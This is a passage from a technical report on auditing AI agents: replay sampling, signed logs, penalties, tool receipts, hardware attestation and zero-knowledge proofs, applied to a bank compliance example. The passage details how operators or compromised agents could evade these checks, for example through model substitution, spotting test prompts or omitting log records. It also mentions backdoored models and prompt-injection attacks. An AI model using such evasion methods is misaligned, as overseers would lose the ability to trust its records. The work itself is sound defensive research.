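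A verifier can also check riskier interactions with higher probability. To estimate the overall failure rate, it must then weight each failure it finds by the inverse of the probability that the interaction would be checked. A failure found in an interaction with a 2 percent chance of being checked represents about 50 failures, while one found in an interaction that is always checked counts once.

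#### Which actions are consequential?

A report that wrongly clears a trade looks the same in the log as one that rightly clears it, so the verifier can't select only reports that flag something for replay. Selecting every session in which the restricted list returned a match is better, but an altered model could avoid triggering a match. In the earlier example, the agent's first call requested trades from 1 to 14 September. If the model had requested 10 to 14 September instead, the database would not have returned the Harrow purchase of 9 September, and the agent would have had no reason to look up Harrow. Given those results, A would also have written a clean report, so a replay of the last call would pass.

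The verifier should therefore select sessions by what the bank asked for, such as every review of an employee with access to confidential deals, and replay all the calls in each selected session. An operator who learns the selection rule can still deviate in the other interactions, so the random sample of those has to remain large enough to create a real risk of being caught.

### Test prompts and committed records

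All of this assumes that the operator can't tell which interactions the verifier will check. An auditor who sends test prompts while posing as a customer has to hope that they look like ordinary traffic. *IMMACULATE* assumes that they do. It also assumes that a dishonest provider is motivated by profit and cheats on at least 10 percent of requests.

A provider that recognises test prompts is much harder to catch. Suppose it declares model A but uses model B for 10 percent of its traffic, and B always fails the check. If the provider treats the auditor like any other customer, 44 test prompts have a 99 percent chance of revealing B at least once. If it recognises nine in ten test prompts and runs A for those, the auditor needs 459 for the same chance, and if it recognises all of them, no number of prompts will reveal B.

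Making test prompts look ordinary can also make them less informative. Lu and colleagues send realistic coding tasks through an agent program that the auditor controls, so the requests have the same format as normal traffic. The agent's behaviour on those tasks barely distinguished Qwen3.5-27B from its closest substitute, with an AUC of 0.55. Separate probes of individual token ranks had an AUC of 1.00, but a provider could presumably recognise these more easily.

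Drawing from records of real traffic avoids this problem, provided the operator has committed to the records first:

1. The operator stores each interaction and publishes a hash of it.
2. The verifier later draws record numbers at random.
3. The operator hands over the chosen records, and the verifier checks them against the hashes.
4. The verifier replays the declared model on the recorded inputs.

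An operator can't improve its odds of avoiding detection by behaving well only for auditors. The agent answers requests from real users, and the verifier chooses which records to check only afterwards. By then, the operator can't change those records without causing a hash mismatch. It can still deviate rarely and hope that the verifier doesn't draw the affected records.

In EigenAI, the operator commits to a result before knowing whether anyone will check it. Alves and colleagues have the operator publish the encrypted request and output with a signed receipt, and anyone can then challenge the result for a fixed period. *IMMACULATE* does this only in part. The provider commits to its logits before the auditor reveals who they are, but the provider could still have recognised the auditor's prompt before answering.

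#### What the log needs

The commitment has to cover everything that could affect the verdict. In Alimoğlu's design, it fixes the input, the output, the context (such as the model version, seed and tool results) and a policy that sets the similarity measure, the threshold, the software environment and how long the operator must keep the records. If the commitment left out the policy, an operator could pick a lenient threshold after seeing its own output. The protocol assumes that the operator set the policy beforehand but can't enforce this. Alimoğlu suggests that the party requesting the work could sign the policy in advance.

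The log also has to be complete, because an operator could leave out the harmful interaction. Alimoğlu links each record to the one before it, which makes it hard to remove a record later. The bank can also check that every report it received has a matching entry in the log. An interaction that the bank never sees, such as a payment sent elsewhere, needs some other witness.

A hash can't be checked without the text it was computed from. Alimoğlu's software therefore treats a record that the operator doesn't produce in time like a failed comparison. This is harsh on an operator whose network failed, but the protocol can't distinguish a network failure from a refusal.

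The random draw has to be unpredictable too. If the firm knows in advance that the verifier will check every twentieth record, it can deviate on one of the other nineteen. The verifier should choose which records to check only after the firm has published its hashes.

#### Behaviour that has not happened yet

Committed records show what the agent did, but not what it would do on an input it hasn't received. If the firm runs a copy of A with a backdoor and no input has triggered the backdoor yet, the log may be identical to the one A would produce.

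Behera and Payal (2026) give a simple proof in *Post-Audit Mirage* that no analysis can solve this problem. If a safe deployment and a harmful one produce the same record, any rule based on the record makes the same decision about both. A rule that declines to decide in 20 percent of cases has to split the other 80 percent between "deploy" and "hold", so it either approves the harmful deployment at least 40 percent of the time or blocks the safe one at least that often. They built 272 pairs of simulated deployments with identical records, and all nine decision rules they tried gave the same answers for both members of each pair.

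New evidence can distinguish the two, but slowly when the harm is rare. Behera and Payal also simulated monitoring after deployment in 18 settings, which differed in the size of the harm, how common the affected group was and how many outcomes the monitor received. The monitor met their standard for reliable decisions within 20,000 observations in only four settings.

For the bank, this means continuing to sample each month's records, even if the earlier ones were clean. Once a backdoor has affected a report, a replay with an unaltered copy of A may expose the backdoor if the verifier samples that report.

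### When penalties deter

A low chance of detection may be enough if the penalty is high. For an operator who has put down a deposit with EigenAI, Alves and colleagues write the expected gain from cheating as

E = (1 − π)G − πS

where G is the gain if nobody catches the operator, S is the part of the deposit it loses if somebody does, and π is the probability of a challenge. Cheating doesn't pay when E is negative, which requires π > G/(G + S).

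A figure caption in the same paper gives a stricter condition, π > G/S. This would be correct if the operator kept its gain even when caught, since its expected gain would be G − πS. With a gain of $10,000 and a penalty of $90,000, the earlier condition requires a checking probability of 10 percent and the stricter one 11 percent. With the same gain and a $5,000 penalty, the earlier condition requires 67 percent, and the stricter one can't be met even by checking everything. A bank should use the stricter condition if it can't recover the money.

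In practice, π must be the probability that a deviation leads to the penalty. For that to happen, the verifier must draw the interaction, the comparison must fail, and somebody must pursue the failure. With 500 random replays, π is at most 5 percent for the single false clearance among 10,000 interactions. The penalty must then exceed 19 times the gain, so if the clearance is worth $1 million to the operator, the penalty must be above $19 million.

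Cheating to cut costs is much easier to deter. If model B saves three cents per call and the firm uses it for 500 of the 10,000 calls, the firm gains $15. If B's outputs fail the check, replaying 500 randomly chosen calls will almost certainly reveal the cheating, so even a small penalty makes it unprofitable. *IMMACULATE* is designed for this kind of cheating and explicitly excludes attackers willing to use extra computation to serve a different model.

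The formula can also help set the checking probabilities in a risk-weighted sample. With a $1 million penalty, an action worth $10,000 to a cheat needs a checking probability of about 1 percent, one worth $250,000 needs 20 percent, and one worth $4 million needs 80 percent. These figures assume that a replay always detects the deviation and that the operator loses its gain when caught.

#### When penalties fail

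Penalties can't deter an operator whose gain is large compared with everything it could lose. A small firm can abandon a deposit, and a court can't collect more than the firm owns. Penalties also do little against someone whose aim isn't money, such as a saboteur.

The penalty may also fall on someone other than the cheater. An intruder who alters the compliance agent's model loses nothing when the bank penalises the firm, though the penalty would give the firm a reason to guard its systems better.

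A penalty can also fail if a false result is discovered too late. EigenAI treats a result as final once the challenge period ends, but a false clearance might not be discovered until a regulator investigates the trade months later. The bank would want the deposit to remain at risk for as long as such investigations usually take.

Someone also has to run the checks. EigenAI offers cheap "light audits", in which a few randomly chosen nodes rerun a request, but an operator can't lose its deposit through a light audit alone. Alves and colleagues count these audits towards π, which is right only if a failed one leads to a full challenge. They suggest using usage fees to pay small bounties for light audits. Without payment, people may stop checking when everyone seems honest, which would lower π.

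Finally, a large penalty needs a check that honest operators almost never fail, such as EigenAI's exact comparison. If the bank compared texts and penalised every failure, an honest firm with 500 replays a month and a 2 percent failure rate would receive about ten penalties a month. Deterring a single harmful action would then depend on a person reviewing each failure and recognising the one caused by the harmful action.

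## Trusting the recorded inputs, and chains of agents

Unpredictable sampling and heavy penalties do little good if the records are false. Suppose the firm wants to hide the Harrow purchase. It changes the restricted list's response, r₂, from "restricted since 7 September" to "not restricted" and runs model A on the altered text, which produces a clean report. When the verifier replays the call on the same altered text, A produces much the same report, so the check passes.

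### Two signatures on every input

Zhou's defence is to have someone other than the suspect vouch for the input. Each time one party hands text to an agent, the ledger in Zhou's design gains a record containing:

- a sequence number and the time;
- the identities of the sender and receiver, with hashes of their certificates;
- hashes of the input and the output;
- the seed, the model version and a hash of the tool list;
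- a hash of the previous record;
- the signatures of both parties.

An agent could later claim a different input only if it had a second text with the same hash or the sender's private key. The verifier can also get the original text from the sender, so it doesn't have to rely on the suspect agent for it.

How much this proves depends on who the sender was:

- If a human or an organisation sent the input, Zhou's threat model assumes that the sender is honest, so the signed hash fixes what the agent received.
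- If an honest agent sent it, the same argument applies.
- If a compromised agent sent it, the two agents can agree on an invented text and both sign it.

Zhou argues that the last case does no harm, because the chain stops counting as verifiable at the compromised sender anyway. But Zhou's measure of how far a chain is verifiable stops only at agents that declare the reproducibility level "none". A compromised agent can declare "full", and the measure will then count it as verifiable.

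The verifier can solve much of this problem by also replaying the sender, working back along the chain until it reaches an honest sender, whose signature establishes what the first compromised agent received. If that agent passed on invented text, replaying its declared model on the genuine input should produce a different output. The verifier must also check that each agent's recorded output has the same hash as the next agent's input. The compromised agent can then avoid detection only by claiming that the invented text came from a tool.

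Each record contains the hash of the previous one, which protects the ledger as a whole. If someone edits record 40, its hash no longer matches the one in record 41. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute every later record and get all the parties to sign again. This is hard when the parties belong to different organisations. If one firm runs all the agents, it may hold all their keys, and then the only independent signatures are the bank's, on the request it sent and the report it received.

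### What the signatures leave out

A signature shows that nobody has altered a record, but it can't show that every interaction was recorded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that more signing can't solve this problem, using an argument much like Behera and Payal's about identical records. If an agent sends two approved emails and leaves a third, unapproved one out of its log, the log looks the same as if it had sent only the first two. A rule based only on the log therefore can't establish that every email was approved.

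The remedy is a second record that neither the agent nor its operator writes. In a worked example, Zhao compares an agent's correctly signed log, which lists three external emails, with the mail gateway's log, which shows four. The auditor still can't be sure the agent sent the fourth, because a person might have used the same account. In an experiment that Zhao cites, a hash-chained log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

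The end of a hash chain is especially easy to remove. The first 90 records of a valid 100-record chain also form a valid chain, so a verifier who sees only those 90 can't tell that ten are missing. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents that design genetic material, therefore lets the verifier check the log against a record count and latest hash obtained from elsewhere. Without them, an administrator who controls both the log and the checking software can cut the log short, or rewrite it and recompute the chain, undetected.

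Publishing the latest hash is one way to keep it out of the operator's control. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that regularly posts a hash of its log to a public blockchain, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. The operator then can't rewrite earlier records unnoticed, or show one history to the bank and another to a regulator. But Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly don't promise a complete log, and after an attacker takes over the machine, new entries may already be false when the machine writes them.

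The central operator of Zhou's own ledger can't alter the signed records unnoticed, but Zhou has to assume that it doesn't leave any out or change their order. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the component that authorises an agent's actions grants permission only after it has durably stored the record. This prevents gaps only for actions that need that component's permission.

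The agent's program can also change the model's output after the model has answered. If A writes a report that flags Harrow and the program sends the bank a version without the flag, the bank's copy won't match a replay, so the verifier has a good chance of noticing. A changed tool call is harder to detect. Suppose A asks for trades from 1 to 14 September, and the program stores that request but queries the database for 10 to 14 September. The stored model output is genuine, so its replay passes. The shorter query would appear in the database's log but not in the agent's own records.

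A signature from the model's provider can at least stop the firm from inventing A's replies. In Guan's design, the provider signs the request and the reply together, so neither can be swapped later without making the signature invalid. Anthropic and Google already sign parts of some replies. But according to *Beyond Training* (2026), these signatures let the provider recognise its own model's reasoning or tool calls when a customer sends them back, and don't prove to a third party where that content came from.

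### One unverifiable agent in a chain

The bank's job could easily pass through several agents. Suppose a compliance officer sends the request to agent 1, which plans the review. Agent 2 summarises the employee's trades, agent 3 compares them with the restricted list, and agent 4 writes the report. Agent 2 uses an erratic model and declares "none", so no replay can test it.

| Agent | What a replay can show | Traceable to the officer's request? |
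|---|---|---|
| 1. Plans the review | The plan matches A's, given the officer's signed request | Yes |
| 2. Summarises the trades | Nothing | No |
| 3. Checks the restricted list | The findings match A's, given agent 2's summary | No |
| 4. Writes the report | The report matches A's, given agent 3's findings | No |

If agent 2 secretly ran another model that left the Harrow purchase out of its summary, agents 3 and 4 would still run their declared models on that summary. Their replays would pass, but the bank would get a wrong report.

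Zhou's Chain Verifiability Theorem generalises this. In a chain of agents numbered 1 to n, with a trusted human or organisation at position 0, the chain verifiability depth is the position k of the first agent that declares "none". By the theorem, nobody can verify that the output of an agent after position k came from a legitimate computation starting at position 0, even if that agent is perfectly repeatable.

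The proof is by induction:

1. Agent k's declared model would have produced some output o*. Because no replay applies to agent k, it may have run a different model and produced o′ instead, with a valid certificate and a valid signature.
2. Agent k + 1 receives o′. A replay shows that it processed o′ correctly, but the verifier can't tell whether o′ equals o*.
3. The output of agent k + 1 therefore has an unverifiable origin. It is the input to agent k + 2, so the same argument applies there and at every later position.

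Missing records have the same effect. The chain auditability depth is the position of the first agent whose incoming record is missing. If the ledger has no record of what agent 2 sent to agent 3, the depth is 3. The verifier has no authenticated input for replaying agent 3 and can't trace agent 4's work back past the gap.

A result can be traced only as far as the shorter of the two depths, because every step needs both a record and a working replay. If agent 2 can't be replayed and agent 3's incoming record is missing, the depths are 2 and 3. Recovering the record wouldn't help, because the trace already breaks at agent 2.

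Zhou's numbering has a small flaw. A chain of n agents gets depth n both when it has no gaps and when only the last agent is unverifiable. With four agents, a reader therefore can't tell from a depth of 4 whether the final report is verifiable. If a chain without gaps got depth n + 1 instead, the number of traceable agents would always be the shorter depth minus one.

### Most chains already have gaps

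The theorem is correct but matters less than it seems to, because it covers only what agents pass to one another. Useful agents also read databases, web pages and files, which replay can't verify because no declared model produced them. Even if all four agents were perfectly repeatable, agent 2's summary would depend on what the trade database returned, and agent 3's findings would depend on the restricted list. A requirement to trace every input back to the officer's request would therefore fail at the first tool call.

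Attackers can use these gaps. If a web page contains hidden instructions and model A follows them, a replay on the recorded page will probably follow them too, and pass. Zhou cites a collection of traces from an NVIDIA research assistant in which all 2,596 attacks on the unprotected system succeeded. Zhou's ledger would have let an investigator find the step at which the poisoned text entered, but it wouldn't have blocked such attacks.

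Knowing which step to examine also helps in the four-agent chain. If agents 1, 3 and 4 pass their replays, the verifier can concentrate on agent 2. Someone can then compare its summary with the database's answer and see that the Harrow purchase is missing. If nothing is missing, the report may be good even though nobody knows which model wrote the summary. The theorem limits what a verifier can prove about the origin of later outputs, but it doesn't imply that they are wrong.

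Zhou suggests a similar human check, hardware attestation, or running the step twice as ways to restart verification after an unrepeatable agent. Attestation can show which model wrote the summary, while a human reader can only judge whether the summary is accurate, which is what matters most for agents 3 and 4.

### Signed tool results

The forged answer from the restricted list would be much harder to pass off if the list's server had signed the real one. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) instead describes receipts that the agent's own runtime creates and signs for every tool call, with hashes of the query and the result. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't invent a search and produce a valid receipt for it. But the firm does have the key and could sign any answer it likes.

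*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) instead has the called service sign a receipt. After answering a query, the restricted list's server would sign a receipt containing hashes of the query and the answer, encrypt the contents so that only the agent's owner can read them, and publish the receipt in a public log. If the bank holds the owner's key, its verifier can decrypt the receipt, hash the r₂ in the firm's record and compare the two hashes. A false "Not restricted" in the record would not match the hash in the receipt. In Figuera's tests, creating a receipt took about half a millisecond, and each receipt was under half a kilobyte.

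A dishonest firm could avoid leaving a receipt by never querying the restricted list. If replaying A on x₂ produces a query to that list and no matching receipt exists, the verifier has found a missing lookup. Figuera also notes that a service can collude with the operator, and that a log holding twenty receipts can return only ten, each of them valid. The larger problem is that services have to choose to issue receipts, and Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero.

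#### Notarised web connections

A notarised connection needs no change at the server. An ordinary encrypted web connection can't serve as evidence, because the two ends share the session's keys. The firm could encrypt an invented reply with those keys, and an outsider couldn't distinguish it from a real one. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, add an independent notary to the connection:

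1. The agent's host and the notary set up the connection jointly, using a protocol in which neither can complete it alone.
2. The host sends its request and reads the reply. The notary doesn't see either in readable form.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange.
4. The host later shows the verifier selected parts, leaving out secrets such as passwords, and the verifier checks them against the notary's signature and the server's public key.

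Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that uses this method for its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent gets public price data through a faster relay, which runs inside a TEE and can read everything that passes through it. A trading decision took 5.8 seconds on average when the model call was notarised, and 4.2 seconds when that call also went through the relay.

Notarisation slows calls more as a conversation gets longer. In tests with five models and short messages, the first notarised call took 16 to 77 percent longer than a direct one, and the 32nd took roughly two to eight times as long. The public notary in those tests also accepted only 4 kilobytes of outgoing data per session. A 10,000-token prompt is around 40 kilobytes, so many agents would need their own notary with more capacity.

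The method relies on an honest notary, because one that colluded with the firm could sign an invented exchange. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that the host can also reuse old proofs or show only the convenient ones. Reusing old proofs is a danger for the bank because Harrow joined the restricted list on 7 September, and a proof from 5 September would truthfully show "not restricted". The verifier therefore has to check the date of the exchange as well as its contents, which requires a trustworthy timestamp.

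In a related approach, *Binding Agent ID* (2025) has the agent record the encrypted connection and prove cryptographically that the server's response contained particular data, without revealing the rest. The shared-key problem seems to remain unless another party takes part in the connection, because the agent's host has the keys it needs to fabricate the response.

Notarisation can cover the model call too. If the bank distrusts the firm but trusts the provider, a notarised connection to the provider's API would show which model the firm requested and what came back. The bank would then need no replay or similarity threshold for that call, as long as the firm had notarised it at the time. Notarisation wouldn't detect a provider that serves model B under model A's name.

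### Where to put the most repeatable models

The trust tree records which agent delegates to which. Zhou concludes from the theorem that designers should put highly repeatable models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 in the nine-model study, in the tree's interior and erratic ones, such as Kimi K2.5, only at its leaves, where they delegate to no other agent.

This rule doesn't make sense when leaves pass information to other agents, as they often do. In a pipeline like Zhou's five-agent research assistant, the research agent can be a leaf in the delegation tree and still supply the material that the analyst and the writer use. An unverifiable model there affects nearly everything downstream. The rule should be based on how data flows between agents instead of how tasks are delegated.

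An erratic model may be a bad choice even at the true end of the flow. It can't affect any later agents there, but the bank reads and acts on its report. If the bank can verify only three of the four agents, it might prefer to give the unverifiable one a task that a person can easily check, such as copying trades into a table.

Repeatability also depends as much on the service as on the model, so a designer should measure the intended service before assigning it a position. A model that reproduces its answers perfectly may still repeat the same mistake every time, so the bank shouldn't give up much accuracy to make replays easier.

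### A bound for the whole chain

Zhou doesn't extend the Bounded Divergence Theorem to chains. Suppose a chain has five agents, each handling one step per run, and 100 replays of each agent all pass. For a single agent, this shows with 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 4.5 percent. The bank wants to know the share of runs in which at least one of the five steps would fail.

Adding the five limits gives 22.5 percent. As with separate limits for each skill, the chances of error add up too, so the confidence in the sum could be as low as 95 percent. To bring the sum down to 4.5 percent at 99 percent confidence, each agent would need a limit of 0.9 percent with a 0.2 percent chance of error:

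n = ln(0.002) / ln(1 − 0.009) ≈ 690

That is 690 checks per agent, or nearly 3,500 for the chain.

Fortunately, this is far more than the bank needs. Adding the limits allows for all five agents having a failure rate of 4.5 percent at once. If they did, the chance that all 500 replays would pass is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. A better calculation uses all the passes together. If the agents' failure rates are p₁ to p₅, the chance that every replay passes is

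[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)]¹⁰⁰

If the chance that all 500 checks pass is at least 1 percent, the five agents' failure rates add up to at most ln(100)/100, or about 4.6 percent. The share of runs with a failing step can't exceed that sum. So the original 100 checks per agent limit the chain's failure rate to about 4.6 percent at 99 percent confidence, provided the verifier draws them independently and decides in advance to state the limit only if all 500 pass.

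The verifier can also draw 100 complete runs and replay all five steps of each. This takes the same 500 replays and gives a limit of 4.5 percent directly, with each run counting as one check. It also shows whether failures at different steps tend to occur together.

But honest failures accumulate along a chain. If each of five agents fails 2 percent of its honest replays, and the failures are independent, about 9.6 percent of honest runs contain at least one failure. All 500 replays would pass in only about one in 24,000 honest audits. The verifier has to count each agent's failures separately and compare them with that agent's own honest rate, because in a single count for the chain, an erratic agent's usual failures could hide an unusual number from an agent that rarely fails.

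If one of the five agents can't be replayed at all, the calculation gives no useful limit for the chain, because that agent could be running another model every time. The 400 passes from the other four still limit their combined failure rate to 4.6 percent.

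## Replay and hardware attestation compared

Hardware attestation might work for an agent in a chain when replay doesn't. Either can give the bank evidence that the firm ran model A, but they cover different things and require the bank to trust different people.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) distinguishes integrity (nobody has tampered with the computation or its data) from confidentiality (outsiders can't read what they shouldn't) and availability (the system keeps running). A TEE can provide integrity and confidentiality. Replay doesn't provide confidentiality, and it provides only partial integrity because it repeats the model's computation but takes the tool results from the record. Neither provides availability, since whoever owns the machine can switch it off.

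The table assumes that the model itself runs in the enclave and that the bank gets an attestation with every response.

| | Replay | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|
| What a pass shows | The checked outputs match A's, which limits the share of other outputs that wouldn't | The expected software produced this output in a genuine enclave |
| When the evidence arrives | Usually after someone has used the output | With the output |
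| Who can read the prompts | The operator, the provider and the verifier | Only the software in the enclave, apart from leaks |
| Who needs the weights | Whoever runs the replay | Only the enclave |
| Whom the bank has to trust | Whoever vouches for the inputs and whoever supplies the reference copy of A | The chip maker, whoever guards the machine and whoever reviewed the software |
| Cost | Up to one extra model call per check | Special hardware for all traffic, and an overhead of perhaps 20 percent |
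| After a failure | Somebody has to find out why | The bank's software can reject the output at once |

*IMMACULATE* cites the 20 percent figure for NVIDIA's H100. The larger cost may be replacing equipment that has no confidential mode.

### The process and the output

Attestation provides evidence of how a machine produced a report, while replay checks only the report itself. If the firm declared model A but secretly ran model B, and B happened to write exactly what A would have written, the report would pass an exact replay, but attestation would reveal the wrong model. The substitution would not harm a bank that cares only about the report.

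Suppose the firm runs A faithfully but copies the employee data in every prompt to a rival bank. Every replay passes because A did write the reports. An enclave can prevent the copying by denying the firm access to the data, as long as the attested program doesn't send the data out itself. Replay makes secrecy slightly worse, because the verifier has to read the prompts and, if A is a closed model, the provider receives them a second time.

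Attestation has a clear advantage in timing because the bank's software can check it before acting on a report. For the few most important reports, the bank could get much the same benefit from replay by holding each one until a verifier has repeated the calls behind it. With A's weights and prefill, repeating the calls might take only seconds.

For old records, however, replay has the advantage. If the firm ran its agent on ordinary servers in September, nobody can in December produce an attestation for those runs. A verifier can still replay them if the records are complete and the declared model, A, is still available.

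### Is attestation deterministic?

Zhou calls the hardware guarantee "deterministic, not probabilistic". This is true of the check itself. If the enclave works as intended and the bank checks every response, there is no sampling error and no similarity threshold, and a changed software image always gives a different measurement. What remains uncertain is whether the enclave works as intended. For a dishonest operator,

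P(it passes) ≤ P(an assumption is false) + P(it passes | the assumptions are true)

With attestation, the last term is practically zero. With replay, it depends on the number of checks and the quality of the comparison. More checks don't reduce the other term with either method. If the bank thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody can forge attestations for this type of chip, 10,000 valid attestations don't lower that chance, because a good forgery also passes. A forger could also fake every attestation rather than just a few.

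*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes what must be true for an attestation to be trustworthy. The signing keys trace back to a few vendors, such as AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. Anyone who obtains a chip's key, or can get a new key certified, could in principle sign an attestation for any software without having the chip. The firmware must also be sound. A verifier should stop trusting a firmware version as soon as someone finds a serious flaw in it, so an attestation can lose its value months after it is signed.

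Gloria Z reports that researchers have published attacks that defeat current TEEs when the attacker has physical access to the machine. These attacks matter more to the bank if the firm it suspects runs the agent on its own servers, because a firm that rents cloud servers would need help from someone at the cloud company to get physical access.

Even with perfect hardware, the measurement may leave something out. According to Gloria Z, the company Trail of Bits treated incomplete measurements as a major source of vulnerabilities when it audited the security of WhatsApp's private AI service. Feature flags, environment variables and start-up options can change what a program does, including which weights it loads. Someone who takes over the operating system after launch might also be able to replace files that the enclave has already measured.

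Zhou acknowledges later in the same paper that TEEs save computation but require trust in the hardware vendor and its supply chain. So attestation gives a nearly certain answer if its assumptions hold, while replay's answer is uncertain even if its own assumptions hold.

Replay and hardware attestation rest on mostly different assumptions, so replay is a useful second check on attested hardware. Suppose an operator who can forge attestations uses B for 5 percent of its calls, and B's outputs always fail a replay. Replaying 59 random calls catches this operator 95 percent of the time. If the chance that the operator can forge attestations is 1 in 1,000, the chance that it can forge them and also escapes the replays is about 1 in 20,000.

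#### A faithful run of a bad model

If A has a dangerous flaw, a replay will reproduce the flaw, and an attestation will confirm that the flawed model ran.

Zhou points out that an attested agent could still acquire new tools without anyone noticing. A replay may also miss a new tool until the model uses it. The bank still has to test the model and vet the tools.

### Replaying disputed runs inside an enclave

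A system can use ordinary GPUs for everyday work and enclaves only when somebody disputes a result. EigenAI, the service with exactly repeatable outputs, does this to keep disputed prompts private. Alves and colleagues describe the process:

1. The client signs a request that fixes the model, software image, GPU type, driver, sampling settings and seed.
2. The operator runs the model, encrypts the request and output with EigenAI's public key, and publishes them with a signed receipt that contains hashes of both.
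3. Anyone who doubts the result can file a full challenge before a deadline.
4. The system draws a committee of verifiers, favouring those who have put down larger deposits.
5. Each verifier starts an enclave with the approved software. Several servers each hold a share of the private key, and they release their shares only after checking the enclave's attestation.
6. The enclave assembles the key, decrypts the record, checks the operator's signature, runs the request again and compares the two outputs byte by byte.
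7. If at least two thirds of the committee report a match, the result stands. Otherwise the operator loses its deposit, part of which goes to the challenger and the verifiers, and the output that most of the committee obtained replaces the disputed one.

The enclaves are there mainly for secrecy. Confidence in the verdict comes from several verifiers getting the same bytes, so one faulty enclave shouldn't change the result. It could do much more damage to secrecy, because it briefly holds the whole private key. Anyone who extracted the key could decrypt every published record that uses it, including records nobody disputed. EigenAI changes its keys periodically, which limits the damage to records from one period.

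Alves and colleagues also say that the operator never sees the plaintext. This seems to conflict with step 2, in which the operator runs the model on the request and encrypts the result. Unless the operator also works inside an enclave, it can read both. EigenAI would hide the bank's employee data from the public and from the owners of the verifying machines, but not from the company that runs the model.

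One honest verifier can detect fraud, but punishing the operator requires votes from more than a third of the committee. If that many verifiers vote dishonestly, they could take an honest operator's deposit. Alves and colleagues therefore have to assume that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the deposits.

### Proving similarity without showing the text

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Zhou uses one to hide the texts from the auditor:

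1. The agent, or a replay service, runs A on the recorded input and gets a second text.
2. It computes a proof that the CharMatch between the recorded text and the second text is at least θ.
3. The auditor checks the proof without seeing either text or the prompt.

On an Apple M2 computer, producing a proof took about 174 milliseconds for texts of 1,024 characters and 750 milliseconds for texts of 4,096. Checking a proof took 1.3 milliseconds. Each proof convinces only the auditor it was made for. Zhou chose this so that an agent can't search for a lenient auditor, but as a result the bank couldn't use the proof to convince a court.

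The auditor still has to trust whoever ran the replay. A dishonest replay service could skip the model and present a copy of the recorded output as its replay. The copy would match the record exactly and pass at any threshold.

There seems to be another gap. The computation that Zhou defines takes the two texts and θ but doesn't compare either text with the hash in the ledger, so a dishonest prover could supply any one sentence as both texts, whatever the agent really wrote. Checking the hash would fix this but make the proof considerably slower, because proving SHA-256 takes a lot of computation.

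### Proving the whole computation

A proof of the model's own computation removes the need to trust a replay service. *Binding Agent ID* (BAID) uses software that converts an ordinary program's execution into mathematical constraints, then proves that they hold for code the agent committed to in advance. According to Zhou, each proof takes about 120 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, and Zhou's own variant is about 690 times faster. That variant proves only a comparison of two short texts, which takes about 19,000 constraints, while BAID proves the whole model's computation, which Zhou puts at around 10 billion.

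Zhou's 120 seconds also looks low next to newer results. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a proving time of 0.40 seconds per token for GPT-2, or about three and a half minutes for a 512-token transcript, which was 767 times faster than the best earlier system. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to size, the same transcript from a 7-billion-parameter model would take more than three hours. Zhou's figure would then have to be for a very short output or much more powerful hardware.

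zkAgent gets its speed from the same property that makes prefill fast. Once the whole transcript is known, the prover can handle all of it in a single pass instead of making one proof per token. The system also covers more of an agent's run than replay does. It adds proofs that each tool result came from an authenticated web connection or from a program that ran correctly, so the bank could check the model calls and the restricted list's answer together. Proving one run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28.

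Another drawback of such proofs is that they work with whole numbers, while models normally run in floating point. zkAgent therefore produces proofs for a quantized version of the model, so "model A" would have to mean that version.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee with much lower overhead. The provider commits to the values inside the model's layers as it generates an answer, and a verifier without a GPU then asks it to reveal and prove selected values. With LLaMA2, this added 0.97 percent of ordinary inference time for the provider and 0.12 percent for the verifier. The chance of missing a wrong output depends on which values the verifier selects. A valid commitment shows only that the provider hasn't changed the values since committing to them, not that A produced them.

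#### Proving only a sample

*IMMACULATE* keeps the full check but applies it to only a few answers. Logging the logits for every answer reduced throughput by 1 percent or less in tests. For each audited answer, the provider must prove how far the logged logits were from those of the committed model.

When a smaller model replaced the declared one, replay exposed at least 42 percent of the substituted answers individually, with an estimated false-alarm rate below one in 100,000. At that detection rate, auditing about 70 queries would give a 95 percent chance of catching a provider that makes the swap on a tenth of its traffic. The 3,000-query audit in the paper's main example is for cheating that is much harder to detect.

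The prototype's "proofs" are recomputations inside an Intel enclave, although the paper's abstract describes auditing without trusted hardware. The prototype is therefore another form of replay in a TEE, but its enclave runs on an ordinary processor, so the provider's GPUs don't need a confidential mode. The general design also allows cryptographic proofs, which would require more computation.

Each audited answer took 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference. At that rate, 3,000 audits a day would take as much running time as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary answers, which is negligible for a service that gives billions. But if 1,000 customers each required 3,000 separate audits, the total would exceed a billion ordinary answers, so banks that use the same provider would do better to share one auditor.

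### Does replay suit agents built on closed services?

Grigor and colleagues, who built the trading agent with notarised web connections, find re-execution "generally unsuitable for API-based agents". They are thinking mainly of committees that rerun every step, or rerun a step when somebody disputes it. They object that:

- repeating the inference of a large model many times costs too much;
- the computation has to be deterministic, which is difficult when an agent reads prices and other data that keep changing;
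- a rerun offers no natural way to show a verifier part of a record and hide the rest;
- dispute procedures are complicated and depend on economic assumptions.

Auditing a sample of logged calls avoids much of this. Replaying 500 of 10,000 calls adds about 5 percent to the number of model calls. Changing prices don't matter, because the verifier uses the recorded price. The secrecy objection still applies unless the replay runs in an enclave. Part of the determinism objection also remains, because many closed models don't reliably give the same output for the same input.

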